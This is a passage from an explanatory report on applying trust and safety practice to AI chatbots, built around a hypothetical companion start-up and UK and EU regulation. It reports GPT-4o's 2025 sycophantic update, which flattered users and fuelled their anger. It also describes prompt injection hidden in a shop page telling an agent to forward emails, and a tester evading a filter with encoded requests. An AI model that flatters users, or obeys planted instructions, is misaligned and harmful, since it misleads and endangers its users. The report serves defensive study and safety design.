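| Written specification of model behaviour | Describe a good reply late in a long conversation | Days to write; no effect until engineers act on it | Easy to edit |
| Training | Teach the model to notice danger that builds up slowly | Weeks to months | A saved older model can return in about a day; removing one learned habit is much harder |
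| Standing instructions, which the model receives with every conversation | Remind the model of the self-harm rule every 20 messages | Hours | Easy |
| Input and output filters | Check the last 60 messages together instead of one at a time | Hours for a word list, weeks for a new classifier | Easy to switch off |
| Features | Suggest a break after two hours | Weeks | Moderate, because users may have come to rely on the old design |
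| Account action | Suspend a creator who keeps reposting the character | Minutes | Easy to restore the account, harder to repair the harm of a wrongful ban |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives timings for two of these measures. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the standing instructions late on the Sunday it recognised the problem. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

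Updating the written specification is the change most easily mistaken for a fix. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document usually targets behaviour up to three months ahead, so a published rule may describe behaviour the models don't yet show.

The start-up would do best to both change the standing instructions that evening and spend two weeks building a filter that checks longer stretches of conversation. It would also save the failed conversations for the next round of training.

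### Retesting and watching the result

The release rule in the test plan requires 300 new attempts to reproduce the same failure. With the new filter, none ends in a serious failure. But on the company's fixed set of 500 permitted requests, wrongful refusals rise from 10 to 45. The filter now blocks people who mention that they used to hurt themselves, including some who are proud to have stopped.

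Engineers change the filter so that it warns the model about possible danger instead of ending the conversation. They rerun both tests with 300 new attempts. There are still no serious failures, and wrongful refusals fall to 12.

The indicator to watch is the share of conversations longer than 60 messages in which the chatbot encourages self-harm. Reviewers had labelled a random sample of 4,000 such conversations before the change, and they relabel it under the new guidance so that the comparison is fair. They find 24 serious failures, or 0.6%. A month after release, a new sample of the same size contains 6, or 0.15%. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.40% to 0.89% and 0.07% to 0.33%, don't overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

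Analysts also count how many users start a new chat within ten minutes of the safeguard activating. If that number rises, people may be restarting conversations to get around the safeguard, and the long-conversation figure would make the product look better than it is. The company should decide in advance how large a rise in any of these numbers will reopen the case.

### Who owns the rules, and who is heard

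Founders or early engineers usually write a platform's first rules, often borrowing from more established companies. TSPA finds that a legal or policy team tends to take over as the company grows. The ISO/IEC standard suggests, as part of its governance commitment, making one team or function responsible for maintaining the rules.

OpenAI spreads the work more widely. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. This probably catches more mistakes, but a start-up with 150 employees also needs one person who is accountable for a bad rule. In the Sergeant Fit case, that could be the policy manager. The filter's lead engineer could confirm that the company can enforce the new wording, since, as TSPA points out, a rule nobody can put into practice has no real effect.

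ISO/IEC also suggest drawing on user research and civil society groups, but don't prescribe a method. In OpenAI's pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The results led to some changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that the participants' views were not broadly representative. For the start-up, a few interviews with people who have recovered from an eating disorder might be more useful than a large survey, because most users have no experience of the problem.

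TSPA advises companies to decide before consulting outside experts whether they want strategic advice or comments on specific details. TSPA's *Important Considerations & Best Practices* recommends discussing payment at the outset, since some experts can't accept it without a conflict of interest. People also disagree about how much say experts should have. At a workshop summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #164 Strengthening content moderation through expert input*, Howard, an academic, argued that scholars should offer frameworks and insights instead of pushing for particular policies, because the rules don't affect them as they affect other groups. A clinician advising a start-up on self-harm is in a different position, because the start-up needs a definite answer about which replies are dangerous, even if it makes the final decision.

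Staff should record each decision. ISO/IEC suggest documenting how the company interprets its rules, including by precedent. A useful entry for Sergeant Fit would contain the relevant messages with personal details removed, the decision and its reason, the version of the rule, and the name of whoever approved it. Without this record, a new moderator may decide a similar case differently. But precedents accumulate, and TSPA warns that an exception becomes "simply an additional rule" once someone documents it. Large policy teams increasingly audit their rules every year, and they can use the audit to delete precedents that no longer make sense.

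A company should revise its rules in response to other changes as well as red-team findings. TSPA's checklist includes a rise in complaints that a rule is confusing, a rise in difficult cases that moderators escalate, a new kind of abuse, a new law and a new feature.

### Rules or judgement?

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, argues that AI companies should focus on what an answer should contain rather than whether it is permitted or forbidden. Social media companies spent fifteen years asking whether a post should stay up or come down, but a chatbot has no existing post to judge because it composes each answer when the user asks. The paper recommends that companies aim for replies that qualified experts would consider reasonable in the circumstances, and care less about whether a reply complies with a policy.

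The essay concludes from this that an input filter should help the model understand the user's situation instead of acting as a gate, much as the start-up's second version did. It recommends putting most of the investment into training, because training shapes the model's judgement. It treats output filters as a last resort and argues that a company relying on them heavily has a problem at an earlier stage.

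Forum AI has a commercial interest in this position because it is building systems to apply expert judgement at scale, which it describes in *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data*. But others have reached similar conclusions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how its model should think and behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules. They worry, for example, that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't serve them, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping the person.

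A companion chatbot could easily go wrong in this way. If it gives a widow a helpline number every time she mentions her husband, she will soon stop mentioning him.

OpenAI argues for explicit rules. Greater intelligence can replace detailed instructions in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it can't settle what a model should do when people's values conflict. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", its meaning is left to the model and the public has nothing to debate. Written rules also help people tell whether a strange reply is a mistake or intended behaviour. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and the Spec's examples show how to apply its principles to hard cases.

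The two sides are closer than they seem. OpenAI combines a small set of hard rules with many defaults that users or developers can change. Askell and Carlsmith keep some absolute prohibitions and accept that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles, but that it also contains definitions, rankings and worked examples.

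Encouraging self-harm meets at least the first of those conditions, so the start-up should keep its ban. Judgement is better suited to deciding how to comfort a grieving user. Even there, Forum AI's standard would be hard to apply without something like a rule. Clinicians in OpenAI's tests often disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable, and a company would still have to write down which experts count and how much disagreement it will tolerate.

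### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version broke the company's written rule against flattery. As well as praising users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had "an entire section" on avoiding it.

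The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made this worse, because people tend to like agreeable answers.

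The checks before launch gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off; some worried about its tone and style |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told the expert testers to look for it. Its research on emotional reliance was also not yet part of the launch process. Managers gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

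OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and by the following Friday it had restored the old model and published its explanation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure mattered.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and other behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial results are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations, which it had not done in April.

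These commitments address the failures OpenAI described. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it leaves out the test scores, the number of testers who objected and how strong an objection must be to stop a launch. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible, so outsiders can now check whether its models follow some of the Spec's rules.

To avoid the same mistake, the companion start-up could let any two testers delay a release for 48 hours by describing a problem in writing, regardless of the ratings. Some delays would be unnecessary, but a two-day delay is minor compared with withdrawing a companion that people already trust.

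## How much of the practice carries over from social media to AI products?

Trust and safety teams learned their methods mostly on material that users posted, and people in the field disagree about how well those methods suit a product that generates its own content. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in 2025, for example, OpenAI's own model had written the replies, so no user had broken a rule and there was no post to remove.

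The World Economic Forum article on safer chatbots, published in August 2025, is optimistic about how much carries over, though it gives its author's view and not the Forum's. Social media companies have spent decades limiting harmful content while protecting people's access to information. The article argues that a team launching a chatbot feature has to weigh the same two goals, even if it reaches different answers. Many people also first encounter generative AI inside a search engine or social network, where staff already know the methods.

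According to Forum AI's essay on content moderation, trust and safety staff who move from social media to a chatbot can no longer treat borderline content differently at each stage of distribution. A social network might host a post without ranking it highly, recommending it to strangers or letting anyone advertise with it. Moderators generally intervene most when the company itself is promoting something to a large audience. In a chatbot, one model supplies the material, orders it and suggests what to talk about next, so the company can't host a reply without also recommending it.

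Moderators also lose many behavioural clues on AI products. People learned to get past word filters with misspellings and coded language, so social networks came to rely on behaviour. A program could detect a misinformation campaign from the speed and pattern of resharing, with little analysis of the posts. Private chats with an AI product have no resharing to measure. Companies can still compare accounts, as Anthropic did when it found a group producing spam, but they have to rely much more on content.

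### Creation, new media and memory

Potapov, of the Tech Coalition, argues that generative AI companies help produce harmful material, whereas earlier platforms only distributed it. This difference may affect AI companies' legal liability. Forum AI cites the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after developing an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, and a US federal judge declined to accept the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's replies. The parties settled in early 2026, leaving the wider question to other courts.

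Creating the material also gives a company more control. A social network can't make its users write kinder posts, but the companion start-up can change what its chatbot says before anyone reads it, so it has less excuse for a harmful reply.

The new media types Potapov raises are less of a break with the past, since social networks have moderated images and video for years. They are difficult because their abilities can be combined. A product that handles text, images, voice and video has 11 possible combinations of two or more, and a fifth medium would raise that to 26. Most would need little testing, but adding voice cloning to a text generator, for example, makes it possible to impersonate someone in a way that neither tool allows alone.

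Memory is probably the biggest change for a companion product. Suppose a man tells his companion chatbot over several weeks about his former partner's new job, her gym and her walk home, then asks where he might "bump into" her. A reviewer who reads only the last chat would see an awkward but innocent question, but the chatbot has enough information to help him stalk her. The start-up's red team would miss this if every test began with a new account, so it would need test accounts with weeks of invented history.

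### Comparing the five practices

| Practice | Transfers unchanged | Needs adapting | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk profile | Rating severity and likelihood from evidence; reassessing before a major change | Feature lists, which mostly cover contact between users | Standard questions about memory, long private chats and model updates |
| Studying real use | Interviews, outside experts, investigations of linked accounts | Automated summaries of private chats in place of public posts | Bystanders who report problems; patterns of resharing |
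| Indicators | Random samples; checks that reviewers agree | Rates per conversation and per user instead of per view; wrongful refusals | A shared measure of slow harms such as dependence |
| Red teaming | Scenarios based on the risk profile; care for testers | Repeated attempts, because the same prompt can get different replies | An accepted pass mark; established tests of memory that builds up over months |
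| Policies and safeguards | Public rules, internal guidance, action against accounts | Changing what the model writes instead of removing posts | Any way to take back a harmful reply once the user has read it |

The World Economic Forum article is right about how to organise the work. A chatbot company, like a social network, needs someone accountable for its rules, a record of its decisions and a review before each launch. But this advice is general enough to suit almost any consumer business, and it doesn't help a company find rare failures deep in long conversations, such as one conversation in 100,000 that goes wrong at the sixtieth message.

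Forum AI is right that finding harm is harder in AI products, but its essay describes a purely private chatbot. Many products, like the start-up's, also have public areas where social media methods still work. The question hardly applies to red teaming, because the major AI developers already practised it while the trust and safety standard left it out, so social media teams may have more to learn from AI developers about it than to teach them.

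Neither the article nor the essay compares outcomes on social media and AI products. The dispute depends largely on whether automated analysis of private chats can replace the bystanders and resharing patterns that social networks relied on to detect harm. If it can't, a company could follow every familiar practice and still not know about the worst harm on its product.

### When the product acts

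An AI agent carries out tasks such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. Suppose the start-up lets its companion read a user's email, manage a calendar and contact people. A man could tell it to message his former partner every day from new accounts. This is ordinary harassment that takes him less effort, and existing rules cover it.

Other harms would start with a third party or with the product itself. A shop's web page might contain hidden instructions for the agent to forward the user's emails, an attack called prompt injection. The companion might also cause harm that nobody intended. If the widow said that she couldn't face anyone this week, it might cancel dinner with her sister, the one person who checks on her.

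ISO/IEC 25389 doesn't obviously cover the cancelled dinner, because its definition of conduct concerns what users do through a product. Stamos and colleagues' test, whether the system worked as its engineers intended, is also hard to apply, because the engineers built the agent to act on what it reads and it did so in the shop example.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, found that agents had limited defences against prompt injection and "compositional attacks", which combine parts that may look harmless separately. They made better safeguards for agents one of five research priorities. They last updated their findings in April 2025, a long time ago for this technology, so their paper is a better guide to the kinds of attack to test for than to how well current agents resist them.

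Agents also need different indicators. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in one out of every 1,000 steps, and the mistakes are independent, a 50-step task has a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ chance of at least one, or about 5%. A company that reported only the 0.1% rate per step would make the agent look much safer than its users would find it. It should also report the rate per task, and separate mistakes the user can undo from permanent ones.

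To red-team the agent, the start-up could give it a fake inbox and a fake shop, hide instructions in both, and see what it does. The matching safeguards might include a spending limit, a log of every action, and a rule that the agent must ask before it pays, deletes anything or contacts someone. If the agent asked too often, though, people would start approving its requests without reading them.

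### Trust and safety and responsible AI

Many AI companies also have responsible AI teams, which study harms that come from AI systems themselves, such as biased decisions or leaks of personal data. François and colleagues describe a divide between the two professions, which use different terms and lists of risks. Separate organisations, training and cultures keep them from sharing tools and lessons.

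Trust and safety teams usually deal with harmful users and content. Frameworks for AI risk also cover protecting users from the AI system and protecting the system from malicious users. The word "safety" causes confusion because some AI researchers use it to mean preventing accidents, while others mean alignment, the effort to steer AI systems towards particular goals and values. François and colleagues prefer a broad definition, the absence of harm to people or the environment.

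At the start-up, an engineer might report that a tester got an explicit love scene out of the chatbot by writing the request in code. The engineer sees a serious failure because the filter didn't work, and the same code might also work for instructions on self-harm. The trust and safety manager sees a legal fantasy between adults and gives it a low priority. The manager is more worried about the widow's conversation, where the engineer can find no attack or forbidden word. Each has noticed something the other would overlook, and they need a common severity scale.

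The divide can also exist between companies, since the developer of the start-up's language model may not know that bereaved people talk to it at night. François and colleagues argue that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use. They also report that most closed models available through an API include some safety filters, while developers who use open models often have to assemble their own from tools that don't work well together. If the start-up switched to an open model to save money, it would have to do some of that work itself.

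The evidence for a divide between the two fields is thin. François and colleagues state it in their introduction without a survey to support it. Their paper came out of a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists in San Francisco, which Mozilla and Columbia University organised to promote openness in AI. People who build shared tools have a reason to stress poor coordination. The World Economic Forum article also calls the fields "often-siloed", but it says practitioners already work together closely and points to the AI sessions at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference. People can attend the same conference and still have separate managers, budgets and incident logs.

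### Grok on X

Grok began as a general-purpose chatbot from xAI. The social network X then built in a version of it, which gave it a much wider audience, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In late 2025, people used Grok to "undress" photographs of real women and children. The realistic fakes then spread across X, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts. The people in the pictures had not consented, and they could become victims without ever having used Grok or X.

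Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that the investigation began with two broad questions: whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from illegal content, and whether it had done the same for risks to children. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had taken measures to stop people using the Grok account to make intimate images, but kept the case open. The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator opened one on 3 February covering both X and xAI.

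Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the part of its case about duties concerning children, without making any findings on it, to concentrate on illegal content. It may return to that part if new information appears.

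As of the October update, the latest on the case page, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. It had not issued a provisional notice, the step in which it tells a company which duties it appears to have broken. It hoped to publish another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can impose the same maximum fine as in any other case under the Act. For the most serious continuing failures, it can also ask a court to block access to the site in the UK.

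The Grok case involves both kinds of product. Once a fake was on X, moderators could use ordinary social media methods, such as detecting copies and removing them quickly. But a user could make another in seconds, so stopping Grok from producing them would have been far more effective. A good risk profile would have treated the image tool as a new feature of a social network full of photographs of real people. Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X's assessment did so. Until it reports, the case is not proof that the established practices failed, because X may not have followed them.

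### Which chatbots UK law covers

Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the same kind of images. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, the Online Safety Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

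Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it may not apply to everything the chatbot produces. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with each other on the service. For pornography that users cannot share there, the main duty is to use effective age checks to keep children from accessing it. In February Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with that duty, but such an investigation would not have dealt with the creation of the fakes.

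The gallery brings the companion chatbot under the Act, but the position differs from one part of the product to another:

| Part of the companion chatbot | Position under the current Act |
|---|---|
| A character's public description and picture | Covered by the duties on illegal content |
| Private replies from a character that another user created | Disputed |
| Private replies from the company's own characters | Generally outside the duties on illegal content |
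| Pornographic images, video or audio that the chatbot makes | Age checks required |

The dispute comes from Ofcom's open letter to companies in November 2024, which suggested that anything a user-made chatbot writes counts as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts this because the Act defines such content as something that other users may encounter through the service. On this reading, the law covers Sergeant Fit's harmless description in the gallery but not the message praising a girl for hurting herself. Ofcom's later statements are closer to this reading than its letter was, since they generally place one-to-one chats outside the duties on illegal content.

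Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, thinks "loophole" is too mild a word. Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of harmful content, and the Act requires companies to assess how easily, quickly and widely content may reach people. A chatbot's private reply doesn't spread, so simply adding chatbots to the list of regulated services might achieve little. A duty to check every conversation could also damage users' privacy. Rei-Anderson adds that other laws, such as data protection law, already apply to some of the harm.

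The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows ministers to extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). It also creates offences of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images. But the law firm says the Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots.

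On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the new power. Ministers are asking only how to close the gap and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom, Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The government's announcement, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, so the same rules may apply to agents. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service *produces* illegal content. This would answer part of Rei-Anderson's objection, because a private reply can be illegal even if it never spreads.

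The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The gap remains until they take effect. The proposals also concern only illegal content, so they would not cover dependence. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) mentions separate forthcoming restrictions for children, including a ban on sexual chatbot interactions with minors and compulsory breaks for under-18s.

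### ChatGPT's search function in EU law

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied an existing Digital Services Act category to part of a chatbot when it named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to get this status, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million.

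The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT could not do this when it launched, but it now includes web search. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish transparency reports. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline.

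*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties apply to the search function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Stan adds that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability.

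It may be difficult in practice to tell which ChatGPT answers belong to its search function. Suppose a user asks about fasting, and ChatGPT searches the web for the first answer but not for the next five. If the fifth answer encourages starvation, OpenAI's auditors would have to decide whether the first search makes that answer part of the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

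## How widely are the practices followed, and do they reduce harm?

There is a fair amount of evidence that companies follow the five practices, mostly from the companies themselves, but much less evidence that the practices reduce harm. Evidence of the first doesn't establish the second, because a company can carry out all five practices and still run a dangerous product, for example if its red team tests the wrong harms or its managers ignore the results.

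### What companies say about themselves

The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership's self-assessment method, now part of ISO/IEC 25389, rates each practice on a five-point maturity scale. The table shows how ISO/IEC define each rating and what it might mean for how the companion start-up deals with gallery characters that encourage self-harm.

| Rating | Definition | At the start-up |
|---|---|---|
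| 1. Ad hoc | The work is incomplete, informal or inconsistent | Whoever is on duty decides |
| 2. Repeatable | The work happens, but without a standard process | Moderators handle cases in similar ways, from habit |
| 3. Defined | The process is documented, used across the organisation and more proactive than reactive | Written guidance tells every moderator to search for copies |
| 4. Managed | Regular reviews and feedback correct faults in the process | Staff check each month whether moderators agree, and revise the guidance |
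| 5. Optimized | The work promotes trust and safety in every aspect, and new ideas and technology keep improving it | Every team considers self-harm when it changes the product |

The start-up could climb from 1 to 4 on this task while its private chats, which the gallery moderators never see, became more dangerous.

The Partnership's 2022 synthesis of ten companies' self-assessments described core moderation processes as mature, according to Morar, but found that the companies had more work to do on using feedback from users and outside groups. Most of the companies said they had begun to formalise the relationship between their trust and safety staff and product teams. Assessing risks before launch depends on that relationship, so some of the world's largest platforms were still at an early stage with this basic practice. The Partnership promised third-party assessments as the next step.

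Outsiders cannot count how many companies have used ISO/IEC 25389 since its publication in June 2025, because the standard is for internal use, leaves public reporting outside its scope and offers no certificates. In February 2026 Sullivan, the Partnership's director, told a webinar that the Partnership had deliberately published guidance first and was exploring how to attach trust and safety to existing certifications (eco's *Applying the DTSP Safe Framework to Hosting, Registries, and Registrars* (2026)). The organisers encouraged web hosts and domain registries to try a light self-assessment, which suggests that they were still seeking users for the standard beyond the large platforms.

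Child safety figures look better. In a Tech Coalition survey, 49 of 57 members reported using formal safety-by-design reviews in 2025. Members also completed 317 "mileposts", the coalition's measure of progress in preventing, detecting and responding to abuse, up from 122 in 2024, according to its annual report. The companies reported these figures themselves, and those that join a child safety alliance are probably more committed to child safety than average. Mileposts also count steps companies took, so they are weak evidence of how much abuse those steps prevented.

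There is less independent evidence about AI companies. When Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises in early 2024, only three had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some rates from real conversations, but each company chose its own definitions. In its *Trust* framework, Tech Coalition asks generative AI developers to report on their child safety policies, their systems (including how they test them) and their outcomes. It asks for outcomes only "where appropriate and feasible", so a developer could describe its testing at length without reporting whether anything improved.

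### What Ofcom found in 104 risk assessments

Ofcom has better evidence because it can demand companies' records. In 2025 it reviewed 104 risk assessments from large and small services, totalling more than 10,000 pages. Its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reported "notable issues" with how providers had assessed risks and kept records.

Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that many providers had not identified the risks of their own features, such as encrypted messaging. Others could not explain how they knew that their moderation worked. Evidence for risk levels, particularly low ones, was often missing, and 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible for the assessment. Naming someone is easy, so a record without a name suggests that nobody had checked it against the guidance.

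Only one of 69 illegal content assessments gave a high rating for suicide offences, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025). The companion start-up, which rated itself high for suicide and self-harm, would have been the second. One major platform claimed to be low-risk for every harm it analysed. The foundation calls the suicide and self-harm ratings "simply not credible". It cites research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds, and almost half of the girls, had come across suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

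The foundation campaigns for tougher regulation and has an interest in finding fault. But techUK, the technology industry's trade association, also reported in *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* that no service had rated itself high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. Some low ratings must be right, since the 104 records came from many kinds of service. The records are also not a random sample, so the share with faults may differ among the thousands of services Ofcom did not ask. Still, Ofcom tells providers in its guidance to choose the higher level when the evidence is inconclusive, and it is hard to see how so many could have followed that rule and produced almost no high ratings.

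Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information. It then asked for a second round, demanding more than 70 new assessments in April 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). It had already told providers to confirm who was responsible for their assessments (Ofcom, 2025). It also expected some services in the Act's special categories to publish summaries by October 2026, and said it would watch whether companies assessed the risks before adding AI features.

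### How Snapchat reworked its assessment

Snapchat was the only one of the 11 that Ofcom took through a formal process called compliance remediation. Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) sets out what happened:

1. Ofcom asked for the assessment under a programme it had opened in March 2025. It found that Snap did not appear to have given an overall risk level for every kind of priority illegal content. Some of the levels it did give may have understated how likely the content was.
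2. Snap sent a revised version, which did not resolve these concerns.
3. Ofcom told Snap that it was considering enforcement action. Snap's senior management then promised a full revision.
4. Ofcom offered a short final chance to fix the problems before it opened an investigation.
5. Snap reassessed the risk of every harm it had identified and submitted the result on 1 December 2025. Ofcom closed the case on 15 January 2026.

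Ofcom (2026) reported "material changes to its risk ratings across the board". It did not publish the old or new ratings, and it said that closing the case did not mean it considered the new assessment compliant.

Under the UK rules, the new ratings determine which safeguards a service should have. By May 2026 Snap had committed to all of Ofcom's recommended measures against grooming, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. Snapchat would block adult strangers from contacting children by default, stop encouraging children to add people they did not know, and introduce stronger age checks for UK users. Roblox and Meta made promises at the same time, so Ofcom's wider campaign on child safety probably contributed to Snap's commitments too.

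This is a well-documented example of a better risk assessment leading towards a safer design, though it took a threat of enforcement and three versions of the document. The company's commitments cannot show whether fewer children on Snapchat have met a groomer since then.

### The complaint about Meta's chatbots

In August 2025, after a Reuters investigation, Meta announced interim changes to its AI chatbots. Media reports said the company would stop training the chatbots to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that the company had considered its guidelines appropriate but now saw them as a mistake.

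A week later the Molly Rose Foundation asked Ofcom's chief executive for an investigation in a letter, *Meta's AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025). Companies had to complete their children's risk assessments by 24 July, and Meta's old guidelines had apparently stayed in force for several weeks after that. The foundation argued that a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, which the Act requires, would have caught risks that Meta was now rushing to fix. It added that none of the more than 40 investigations Ofcom had opened by then concerned a large service.

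The timing is awkward for Meta, but it does not prove a breach. Meta's assessment might have identified the risk and wrongly judged it acceptable, which would be a different failure from overlooking it. It was also unclear how far the Act covered the chatbots. That November, Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, said Ofcom was dealing with AI chatbots "case by case" (Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*).

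Thirteen months after the letter, Ofcom opened its first investigation into Meta under the Act, but it concerns a different product and does not answer the foundation's complaint. Ofcom is examining whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a feature for disappearing photos, before launching it in May 2026 (Fox (2026), in *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). Meta says it carried out the assessment and told Ofcom before the launch (Loupia (2026), in *Instagram : le Royaume-Uni enquête sur les risques de la fonction Instants*). It also points to safeguards such as blocking screenshots and forwarding.

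### Why prevented harm is hard to count

No one can directly observe how much harm a law prevented, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose 40% of teenagers came across harmful content in a month before a new law, and 40% did a year later. If new apps would otherwise have raised the figure to 50%, the law spared one teenager in ten. But if the figure would have fallen to 35% anyway, the law did nothing useful or made things worse, even though the two measurements are the same.

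A second difficulty is that when a harm is rare, its yearly count varies a lot by chance. If conversations with the companion chatbot contributed to an average of four hospital admissions a year, chance alone would produce two or fewer in about one year out of four. The start-up could therefore halve the danger and be unable to tell from one year's count.

Ofcom's first statutory study of the problem, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), came out in October and found that how often children came across harmful content had not changed significantly in the first nine months of platforms' new duties to protect them. The headline of William's (2026) news report, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, goes further than this finding, because a law can reduce harm without a visible fall if the harm would otherwise have grown.

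In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), from a session on 3 November, the witnesses largely agreed with one another but stressed different reasons for this result:

- Jeremy Wright, a former minister responsible for the policy, suggested that online harms were multiplying, so standing still might not mean failure. Wright also thought that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take.
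- Lorna Woods, a law professor whose work shaped the Act, pointed to the delay before Ofcom's codes took effect and said that enforcement was only beginning.
- Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that examined the draft law, blamed Ofcom for reading its powers too narrowly, particularly on whether platforms must look for illegal content before anyone complains.

All three helped create the Act, and Wright and Woods acknowledged that they might be biased towards it. Their explanations are plausible, but each could also be used to excuse a law that did not work. To test these explanations, researchers would need to compare, for example, similar children in countries with and without the law, or services that improved their safeguards early with other services.

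### Before-and-after figures

Some indicators have improved substantially. YouTube's violative view rate, for example, fell by more than 80% between late 2017 and late 2024. YouTube made many changes over that period, so the fall cannot show which of them worked or how much the rate would have changed without them.

The effect of age checks on pornography sites is easier to measure because the checks began on a known date. UK visits to these sites fell by a third after the deadline of 25 July 2025, according to Ofcom figures repeated by AI CERTs, a training company and a weak source. Over the same period, daily use of VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another country, rose to 1.5 million people before settling below one million. Some of the missing visits may therefore have been made through VPNs. The fall also includes adults who did not want to prove their age. It is good evidence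 that the checks changed people's behaviour, but weaker evidence that fewer children saw pornography.

The evidence that the start-up's fix for long conversations worked has the same weakness. The drop in serious failures was too large to be luck, but it might have been caused by a different mix of users that month, or by the fading of a news story that had upset many people.

### Trials of single safeguards

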